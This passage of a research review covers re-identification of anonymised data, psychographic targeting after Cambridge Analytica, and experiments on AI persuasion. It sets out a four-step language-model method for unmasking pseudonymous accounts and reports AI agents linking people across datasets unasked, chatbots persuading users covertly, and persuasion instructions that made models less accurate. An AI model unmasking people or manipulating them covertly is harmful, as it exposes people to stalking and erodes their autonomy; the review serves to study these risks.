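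Some statisticians and companies believe that figures like these overstate the risk. El Emam, who led the Montreal study, argued that a person is less likely to be unique in a larger dataset, because more people in it have similar records. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

Farzanehfar and colleagues tested his method on three months of phone records from a million people. The method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double, and they proved that this assumption gives the lowest possible estimate. When they used it to extrapolate from 200,000 people to a million, with two points known, it predicted that 30% would be unique, but about 70% were. Their own model predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. They could prove only that the share is at least 22%, and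 the proof assumes that people move independently of one another. Their evidence against the 1% estimate is therefore stronger than their evidence for the 93%.

Another objection is that published datasets are usually samples. Suppose an insurer publishes the records of 1% of its customers, and an employer finds exactly one that fits an employee. The record could belong to someone else with the same details, and the employee can plausibly deny that it is his. In reply, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, worked out how likely it is that nobody else in the whole population fits:

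*chance of being unique = (1 − p)^(n − 1)*

Here *n* is the population size and *p* is the probability that a randomly chosen person has exactly those traits. A statistical model estimated *p* from how common each trait is and which traits go together. Even when the model had data on only 1% of a population, the predictions it made with more than 95% confidence were wrong at most about 7% of the time.

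Rocher and colleagues calculated a 77% chance that Sweeney had found the right record for Weld. If the data had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%. They estimate that an attacker with 15 demographic facts could correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Commercial files contain far more than 15 facts. One that Experian sold had 248 attributes per household and covered 120 million Americans.

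In their 2019 retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that attacks only get better, so the organisation that holds the data should have to show that nobody can link the data to individuals. They do see some use in removing names, for example to keep a company's employees from looking up people they know.

The sceptics still have a point that identifying someone takes effort. Uniqueness measures what an attacker could do with the right facts, but the attacker must first collect those facts and find a named source to compare them with. That used to take a specialist or a patient investigator, so most people were not worth the trouble.

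### What language models changed

The Netflix algorithm needs data in a table, but most of what people write online is prose, which language models can read directly. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They chose 338 people whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a description of each person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about nearly all the rest. Its precision was 90% and its recall 67%, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

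It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a method without web search, in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model reads an account's posts and summarises whatever could help identify the writer, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and picks out the closest candidates.
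3. **Reason.** A model compares these candidates with the target in detail and chooses one or none. A stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** A model rates its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer matches, but more of them are right.

The threshold does the same job as the runner-up rule in the Netflix attack.

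In the main test of this method, Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An employer or a stalker would face the same task if they knew someone's name and wanted to find what she writes under another name. At 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. The search step alone found 4.4%, so most of the matches depended on reasoning.

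An adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1% of the people. The comparison is a little unfair because this older method received only a checklist of 332 attributes, such as cities and programming languages, while the models received summaries of everything the person had written. It mainly shows that the older method works poorly on prose.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, made a more even comparison by giving AI agents the original Netflix problem, with 1,000 subscribers to choose from. When the agents knew only two approximate ratings and dates, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the classical method, or 60.2% with a looser date setting. With eight ratings, all of them scored at least 97%. On tidy data, then, a good model helps when there are few clues but makes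 almost no difference when there are many. But the agents worked from general instructions in plain language, whereas experts had to design and tune the classical method.

Other experiments used text that people had produced for ordinary reasons. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work. An AI interviewer had conducted them, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. An AI agent matched six of the 24 to a particular publication, in about four minutes and for less than $0.50 each.

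Li checked the matches by hand. Some of the publications were theses, which have one author, but a paper with several authors only narrows the search. The AI interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out details that made some people easier to find. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their interviews, and called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify the participants in 33 of the interviews and judged that they had found nine, though they could not confirm the matches with certainty.

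Ko and colleagues also ran their agent on 40 of the search histories that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006, and it identified 10 people. They had chosen those 40 because the searches repeatedly involved the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so the success rate for ordinary users would be much lower. The agent identified one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names masked, a member of their own group.

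AI agents have sometimes identified people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues made up pairs of small tables, such as a shop's purchase history and a set of anonymous reviews, with exactly one person in both. They then asked the models an ordinary business question that required both tables. Claude 4.5 linked the person across the two tables in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the average to 7% for Claude and zero for GPT-5, but both did slightly worse at the business task.

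### How far the results apply

These success rates depend heavily on who the targets are. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, and they have probably written more freely about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

In a harder test, the researchers took 9,781 people who discussed films on Reddit and separated each person's posts in the main film community from those in smaller ones. They then tried to match the two sets using only the films mentioned, the opinions of them and the dates. At 99% precision they matched 2.8% of users, while the classical method matched none. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts under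 the same pseudonym for years therefore gets easier to find.

More capable models should also raise these rates, though they cannot use clues that the writer never gave. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 99% precision rose from 36.0% to 45.1% when the checking model spent more effort on reasoning, and companies have released stronger models since.

Lermen and colleagues expect the method to find fewer people among more careful users without making more wrong guesses. They conclude that its guesses would remain reliable, but a smaller share would be correct if the number of wrong guesses stayed the same. For example, if the web-search agent made the same 25 wrong guesses on 338 careful users but found only 50 of them, its precision would be 67% instead of 90%. The agent could avoid this drop by guessing more cautiously, but it would then find even fewer people.

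Precision falls further when many targets have no account in the pool. In most of these tests, every target had one, but an employer looking for employees' secret accounts does not know which employees have them. Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 employees do, and that the method finds 45 of them. If it also wrongly assigns an account to 1% of the other 9,900, it makes 99 false matches, and only 31% of all its matches are right.

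An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues ran their method on 5,000 Reddit users who had no match in the pool. They estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the method could still find about 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision. That would require it to guess wrongly for no more than about one in a million people without a match, and a test on 5,000 people is too small to establish such a low rate. If the real rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%. Lermen and colleagues present the broader claim, that the method works where almost nobody is identifiable, as a conjecture.

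False matches, like other errors in a profile, do the most harm when officials act on them, for example when a government is trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint.

Companies that already trade in personal data may gain the least from these methods. Narayanan and Shmatikov note in their 2019 retrospective that such companies mostly link records through scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, which the companies describe as anonymous. Language models give them a new ability mainly with text that lacks these identifiers, such as forum posts and interviews. People outside the data trade gain more, because a stalker or a small firm can now attempt for a few dollars what used to require an investigator. Many more people can therefore try to re-identify someone, although an organisation that already holds detailed profiles can do more with each name it finds.

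## Did psychographic targeting work before generative AI?

Once an organisation can connect a profile to a name, it can try to influence that person. One method is psychographic targeting, which means choosing or wording messages to fit someone's inferred personality. The best-known user of this method was Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that matched Facebook data to American voter records in 2014. Investigators established a great deal about how the firm got the data but very little about whether it changed anyone's vote, although many people came to see it as proof that profiles can swing elections.

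### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was founded in December 2013 as part of the SCL group of companies. *Opinion of the Commission* (Phillips, 2019), a US Federal Trade Commission ruling that the bankrupt firm did not contest, describes what happened next. The firm's executives learned of research at Cambridge University on inferring personality from Facebook Likes and wanted to sell such inferences to political campaigns. They made a deal with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer there who already had a Facebook app. Because the app was old, Facebook's rules still let it collect data on its users' friends, who had never used it.

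In the summer of 2014 a survey company offered Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and give an app access to their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first. The app then began promising that it would not download "your name or any other identifiable information", but it collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads directly to a profile. It also took their gender, birth date, city, Likes and list of friends. It collected much the same data from the friends, including their names. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app, and the firm got data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook's estimate was up to 87 million people worldwide.

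Kogan used the survey answers to train a model that estimated five traits from a person's Likes: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. He could then score the friends, who had answered no questions. He generally wanted at least ten Likes before he trusted a person's score. Kogan and the firm matched the scores to voter records by name, birth date and location, which gave them personality scores for about 30 million identifiable voters.

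Cambridge Analytica advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), seized the firm's computers and concluded that this may have been an exaggeration. A September 2015 list of the firm's data files included about 500 items of consumer data on 160 million people, 3,000 items on 100 million, and Facebook Likes for 30 million. The ICO did not have a complete list, but someone who appeared in every file on this one would have had about 4,100 entries, ten of them from psychological inventories.

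The ICO found nothing unusual in the firm's methods. Analysts there mostly downloaded free, widely used software and tried different models to find the one that predicted best. The models had some success with people whose data was used to train them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

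It is still unclear whether anyone used the personality scores in the 2016 presidential campaign. The ICO suspected that campaigners used some of Kogan's data, but it could not tell from the surviving files whether any particular campaign had done so. It did find evidence that the firm had applied similar models, including ones that predicted personality traits, to data from the Republican National Committee. Campaigners may therefore have used personality scores in 2016 even if they did not use Kogan's data. The ICO ruled out the popular claim that his data had helped to win the Brexit referendum, because the data he passed on covered American voters.

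The firm had already tried the method in the 2014 midterm elections. It made advertisements for a political group run by John Bolton, later Donald Trump's national security adviser, with a version for each of the five traits. The version for agreeable people was called "A Safer World for Our Children". The firm afterwards boasted that it had helped elect Thom Tillis to the Senate. A researcher interviewed by Quartz pointed out that outsiders can't check this because the algorithms no longer exist. Tillis's win doesn't show that the advertisements worked, because he might have won without them. To find out, someone would have had to show similar voters an ordinary advertisement and compare the two groups.

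### Selling make-up to introverts

Psychologists had made such comparisons, though with products instead of candidates. In 2012 Jacob Hirsh and colleagues asked 324 people to judge five advertisements for the same mobile phone, each written to appeal to one of the five traits. The more closely an advertisement matched people's own personality, the more they tended to like it. But the study was a survey, so it didn't measure whether the advertisements led anyone to buy the phone.

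Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested the idea on Facebook by counting real purchases. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used single Likes that tend to go with a trait. They treated people who liked "Stargate", a science fiction series, as introverts and people who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts. For a week, a British beauty retailer showed women in both groups advertisements written for introverts or for extraverts.

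| Advertisement | Women reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to personality | 1,576,505 | 5,210 | 238 | 15.1 |
| Mismatched | 1,553,488 | 5,136 | 152 | 9.8 |

Matching raised the rate of purchases by 54%, which amounted to one extra purchase for every 19,000 women who saw a matched advertisement. It added 86 sales in a campaign that reached more than three million people. The retailer could still consider this a success, because it spent about £1,900 on each half of the campaign, so each purchase cost it £8.06 in advertising with matching and £12.66 without. But for someone worried about mass manipulation, the number of people who behaved differently should matter more than the ratio between costs and sales.

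Showing people the wrong advertisement is also an odd baseline. A retailer that knew nothing about its customers' personalities would probably test both advertisements and show everyone the better one, so this is the fairer comparison for the amplifier test. The necessary figures are in the study's results, broken down by audience:

| Purchases per 100,000 women | Advertisement for introverts | Advertisement for extraverts |
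|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women | 11.4 | 14.4 |

The advertisement for introverts did better overall, with 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women across both groups. Matching the advertisement to each woman's profile produced 15.1. Using the profile therefore added about 1.5 purchases per 100,000 women, a gain of 11% instead of 54%, and with so few purchases even that could be chance.

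In a second study, Matz and colleagues advertised a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. The campaign reached 84,176 people, and those who saw an advertisement matched to their openness were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one. Nearly all of the difference came from people low in openness, of whom 0.96% installed the app after a matched advertisement and 0.41% after a mismatched one. Among people high in openness, the mismatched advertisement did slightly better, with 0.54% against 0.48%, but this difference was well within chance. The company could have shown everybody the advertisement meant for people low in openness and done at least as well, without knowing anyone's personality.

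The third study promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were rather introverted. An advertisement suggesting a puzzle to wind down after a hard day led 0.37% of the people it reached to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual call to "intense action". That is 50 more installations per 100,000 people. But the researchers did not show the two advertisements to extraverts, so the main comparison cannot establish whether the new message did better because it suited introverts or because it had more general appeal. They refer to further analysis suggesting that general appeal did not fully explain the difference.

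Matz and colleagues regard their results as a conservative estimate, since they knew only one Like per person. A full record of Likes would identify introverts more accurately. But they chose Likes from the extremes of each trait, and most people are nearer the middle, which gives advertisers less to match an ad to.

### The trouble with Facebook's delivery system

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that these were not true experiments, because who saw which advertisement was not random. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's software chooses which members of it see the advertisement. The software predicts who is likely to respond and learns from the first responses. If the first few buyers are women in their forties who often shop online, it will look for more women like them. It does this separately for each advertisement, so two advertisements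 aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people.

Braun and Schwartz (2021) explain why this "divergent delivery" spoils comparisons between advertisements. If advertisement A sells more than B, A may be more persuasive, or the software may have shown it to people who were already more likely to buy. In the crossword study, 18,210 conventional people saw the advertisement written for them and only 8,926 saw the other one. A coin toss would have divided them about equally, so something else affected who saw which advertisement, though the imbalance doesn't prove that the two groups differed in other ways.

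Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results, and their design partly guards against that possibility. If the software merely favoured frequent shoppers, it would have raised sales from matched and mismatched advertisements alike. To create a false matching effect, the software would have had to find better customers for the introverts' advertisement among introverts and for the extraverts' advertisement among extraverts. The results also remained after the researchers controlled for age.

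One result of the beauty campaign nevertheless fits the objection rather well. Women who saw a matched advertisement were no more likely to click on it, but those who did click were about 50% more likely to buy something. A more appealing advertisement would be expected to attract more clicks. Matching may have attracted fewer idle clicks and more from women interested in buying, but it is at least as plausible that the software sent the matched advertisements to women who were already readier to buy. The women's ages alone would not reveal that difference. The field studies are therefore decent evidence that matching can help, but they are a poor guide to how much.

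### Personality and politics

A political party is harder to sell than a crossword because most voters already have an opinion of it. In *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting*, Zarouali and colleagues (2022) chose which advertisement each participant saw, which avoids the problem with Facebook. Participants wrote messages on an imitation of Facebook, and an algorithm estimated from their words how extraverted they were. Each participant then saw a political advertisement that either fitted or clashed with that estimate. A second experiment did the same with emotional advertisements, on the theory that introverts are more sensitive to gloomy messages. In both experiments, the matching advertisements were more persuasive.

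According to DutchNews' *Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows* (2020), Tom Dobber, one of the researchers, told a Dutch broadcaster that nobody could get a supporter of the right-wing VVD to vote for the Green Left, but that a matched advertisement might give an undecided voter the final push. The experiments measured opinions just after people had seen one advertisement in a quiet setting, whereas during a campaign they would see dozens, many of them from the other side.

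*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a more recent group of experiments, which used real political advertisements that had run on Facebook in Britain between 2019 and 2021. Software scored each advertisement for its appeal to open-minded people, and participants then saw some that fitted them and some that did not. The matched advertisements remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned people that someone might be targeting them. This suggests that revealing the method does not remove its effect, which bears on the earlier dispute about whether manipulation has to be hidden.

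These studies have the same weakness as the beauty campaign's headline figure. They compare messages that fit the recipient's profile with messages that don't, whereas a campaign without profiles would send everyone the message that had worked best overall.

### How much can any political message do?

Tailoring multiplies or adds to the effect a message already has, which in politics is usually small. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements. Their best estimate of the average effect of such contact on whom people vote for in an American general election was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes changed minds, but the change had faded by the time people voted.

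An average of zero could hide large effects that cancel out. If an advertisement won over introverts and repelled extraverts in equal numbers, a campaign that could tell them apart would gain a great deal. To look for this kind of variation, Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and in safe and contested states. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, summarizes the research as finding that political advertisements have "small and uniform effects".

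Coppock and colleagues compared people mainly by party, so they could have missed differences between personalities. But party affects how people interpret political messages more than almost anything else does. Party made so little difference to the effect of an advertisement that it would be surprising if extraversion made a large difference.

### Why uniform responses leave little to tailor

People can differ in how they respond to messages without giving a campaign any reason to tailor them. Suppose that Hanne is easily persuaded and her neighbour is stubborn, but that the same advertisement works best on both. A campaign that knows this might decide to contact only Hanne, but it has no reason to write her a different message. Tailoring the wording pays only if the best message for one person is not the best for another:

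*gain from tailoring = share of people who respond better to another message × how much better they respond*

Suppose message A works best for most voters, but a fifth of all voters would move half a point further if they saw message B. A campaign that knew exactly who those people were would gain an average of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points per voter by showing them B instead.

Real profiles contain mistakes, which reduce the benefit of targeting further. Suppose a model finds 60% of the people who prefer B, and 60% of those it picks do prefer it. The campaign then sends B to 20% of the electorate, made up of 12% who prefer it and 8% who would have moved further with A. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, the average benefit falls from 0.1 points to 0.02. Larger differences between people would justify the effort, but political scientists have seldom found them.

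Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested a set of messages about American policies and trained a model to predict which message would work best on whom. They then tried the model's choices on new people and compared them with messages picked at random and with the single message that had tested best, which is the right baseline for measuring what targeting adds. When all the messages were about the same policy, the tailored choices were on average at least 70% more effective than either alternative. If the best single message would move opinion by 3 points, the tailored choices would move it by about 5.

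So people don't always respond alike, and a campaign can sometimes exploit the differences. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies in the study. It was smaller in a second study, where the model was used to choose which issue to raise with each person instead of which argument to make. Combining ideology, age and moral values also worked no better than using one attribute, according to MIT Sloan. A campaign can often get that one attribute from a voter list or a survey question, so it would gain nothing from the thousands of other entries that Cambridge Analytica advertised. David Rand, one of the researchers, said they "didn’t find much evidence that microtargeting works", evidently meaning the elaborate kind.

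Most of the practical benefit seems to come from testing advertisements. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) examined 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on their own advertisements in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents, and they included disappointing results that researchers might otherwise leave unpublished. Some advertisements were somewhat more persuasive than others, but the usual theories of persuasion didn't help much in predicting which. A campaign could therefore gain by testing several and running the most persuasive one. The gain is greatest for campaigns with enough money to show that advertisement to millions of people, but it doesn't depend on personal profiles.

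Campaign staff are poor judges of which political ads work. Stafford suggests in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that they mistake what works on people like them for what works on swing voters, who are generally older and less interested in politics. The same error may have helped Cambridge Analytica find customers. People find a message that flatters their own personality persuasive, and can easily imagine everyone else receiving one that suits them equally well.

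Profiles may be more useful for deciding whom to contact. Kalla and Broockman found a partial exception to their average effect of zero when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to identify persuadable voters. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed advertisements for SCL and for campaigns in the Brexit referendum, sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed, according to the ICO. Sorting voters this way needs no theory of personality, and it can save money even if everyone contacted receives the same advertisement.

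The argument from uniform responses is also incomplete, because the experiments usually tested only a handful of messages, which people had written in advance for large groups. People may respond in much the same way to two advertisements that differ in a slogan and a photograph, but their responses to an argument written around one person's particular worries might differ more. Before language models, hardly any campaign could afford to write such an argument for each voter.

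## Does knowing the person make an AI more persuasive?

Language models can write a separate argument for every voter and answer each voter's objections, at almost no cost. The amplifier test requires comparing the same AI with and without personal data, but not all experiments on personalised persuasion do this. Some of the best-known compare a personalised AI with a human, or a message written for one kind of person with a message written for the opposite kind.

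### The largest experiment

The most precise estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the British study that Simon described. It collected 76,977 responses from more than 42,000 people. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The AI's effect is the difference between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

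The researchers tried three ways of personalising. The simplest was to add the participant's starting score and her written explanation of it to the model's instructions, so that the model could respond to her reasons.

Another was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. The examples included each participant's opinions and explanations, along with nine demographic and political facts such as age and party. A model might learn from these examples which arguments suit which people.

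The last method used a reward model, a separate AI system that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted a dozen or more replies, the reward model scored them using the same personal data, and the participant saw the highest-scoring reply.

Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points. The 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The gain is probably real, but personal data made the AI only about 5% more persuasive.

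Some other changes increased persuasion more than a profile did. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. A reward model with no personal data added 2.32 points to freely downloadable models, but only 0.63 points to the leading commercial models, which is not clearly more than a profile added. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had finished training them were 3.5 points apart.

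Hackenburg and colleagues think that the amount of information explains much of this pattern. Changes that led a model to make more checkable claims usually also made it more persuasive, and often less accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than the basic instruction. If most people respond to the same facts, a profile gives a model little to tailor, just as it gave campaigns little to tailor in political advertisements.

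### Where the 81% comes from

Discussions of personalised AI often cite a much larger figure from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. In the study, 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant from a survey: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts produced an 81.2% increase in the odds that a participant would end up closer to the opponent's view.

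People sometimes quote this as the effect of the profile, but the baseline is a human opponent who had no personal data. The 81.2% therefore includes whatever GPT-4 gained simply by being a better debater than the average participant. Without the six facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over the same baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. The profile's own share is the ratio of the two:

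*1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or a rise in the odds of about 49%*

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose that 30% of participants would have reached a given level of agreement after debating GPT-4 when it had no personal facts about them. A 49% rise in the odds would bring that to about 39%.

Even this smaller effect is uncertain. The original article called it statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise. In the example above, the 39% could be anything from 29% to 49%. The researchers now say they cannot conclusively establish from this comparison that personal data gave GPT-4 any further advantage.

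The two studies' results are compatible, since an effect as small as the British one fits well within that interval. The profile may also have helped more in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues because they limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. It could not present many facts, so choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more. But the debates with and without personal data looked similar in style, so it is unclear what GPT-4 did with the six personal details.

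### Personality, donations and heart rate

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report that personalised messages had more influence across four studies with 1,788 people. In the first study, they had GPT-3, an early language model, write one iPhone advertisement for extraverted people and another for reserved people, and asked participants which was more effective. Extraverts tended to choose the one written for extraverts. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements to personalities made no detectable difference.

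Like the Facebook experiments, these comparisons use an advertisement written for the opposite personality as the baseline, which is unrealistic. They also measure which advertisement participants thought was better, and that is easier to influence than what they buy.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that political advertisements tailored to personality were more persuasive than others. They examined what they call a "manipulation machine", which would infer people's personalities from the text they read, then write advertisements to suit them, with no human involved.

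Researchers who compared personalized messages with generic ones have mostly found no gain from personalization. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave participants' details to GPT-4, which wrote each of them a political message in real time. These messages persuaded people, but not significantly more than untailored ones did. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts describe this result as a likely lower bound on the benefit of personalization, since they had tried only one model and one way of instructing it. The later British study partly supports them, because it was large enough to detect a gain of less than half a point.

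*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written arguments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Tailored messages were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic one.

An experiment with money is a useful check because people can change a stated opinion without giving anything up. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave people a ten-cent bonus and six short appeals from cancer charities, and let them divide the money between the charities and themselves. Some appeals matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some matched a very different person. In the first of two experiments, personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, personalised appeals raised 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference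 of about a quarter of a cent. The second result combines appeals written by GPT-4.5 with appeals written by people for readers like themselves.

Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person were less persuasive than generic ones. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's generic appeals 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its correctly personalised ones 4.93, but rated the wrongly personalised ones only 4.55. A persuader who relies on a profile full of bad guesses could therefore do worse than one with no profile.

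Correct personal details can also put people off. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), 407 people made a decision in a fictional scenario with an AI assistant's help. Tailoring the advice to the person's context made the assistant less persuasive, and so did a warm tone. Combining the two made it more persuasive than their separate effects would predict.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by AI with those written by human copywriters. When both wrote for a particular personality, participants liked their work about equally. When both used general techniques, such as an appeal to authority, participants chose the AI's advertisement 59.1% of the time. Neither comparison measures how much the personality data added, but the AI outperformed the humans without it.

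The most striking result for personal data comes from the smallest study, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). In it, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. With these signals, it moved their opinions 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale, or nearly 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is far more than any gain from survey data, though the interval runs from 1 to 18 points.

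Part of that effect might come from a more assertive manner rather than from the signals themselves. When the chatbot received the signals, it was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions and made more statements. The researchers removed the signals and the instructions together, so separating their effects would require a version with the instructions but no signals.

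| Study | Data the AI had | Comparison | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Starting opinion and reasons, in some versions also nine facts | Same AI without the data | +0.43 points out of 100 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds +48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Personal details | Untailored GPT-4 message | No significant difference |
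| Argyle and colleagues | Personal details | One generic message | No demonstrable gain |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | Generic appeal | None, then +2.6% of a ten-cent bonus |
| Matz, Teeny and colleagues, first study | One personality trait | Advertisement for the opposite trait | Match preferred for three traits of four |
| Simchon and colleagues | Personality | Advertisements that did not fit | Matched ones more persuasive |
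| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Same AI without the data or the instructions to adapt | +0.57 points on a seven-point scale |

The scales differ too much to average these figures. But apart from the headset study, the clearest gains come from comparisons with a message that suited somebody else. When the comparison was a good generic message, researchers detected little or no gain from using personal data.

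### How far AI gets without a profile

AI can be persuasive even though profiles add only a small gain. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the studies available in May 2025 and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. That finding is out of date for newer models.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set AI systems against 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI was instructed to provide information, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

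Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at key moments in their own conversations. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write like a debater, with about 55 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds. Normally it wrote 294 words almost at once. The restriction also cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Length and speed therefore accounted for about four points, roughly ten times what personal data added in the 2025 study.

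AI was also better at persuading people to give money. After a conversation with AI, people gave Save the Children 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence.

But these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A company that wanted to change people's minds permanently would probably have to keep talking to them.

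### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Companies' chatbots do talk to the same people for months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether companies could exploit this. They built a chatbot, got 3,160 American voters to use it, and after four weeks randomly assigned them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

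The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ), which is a very small shift. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

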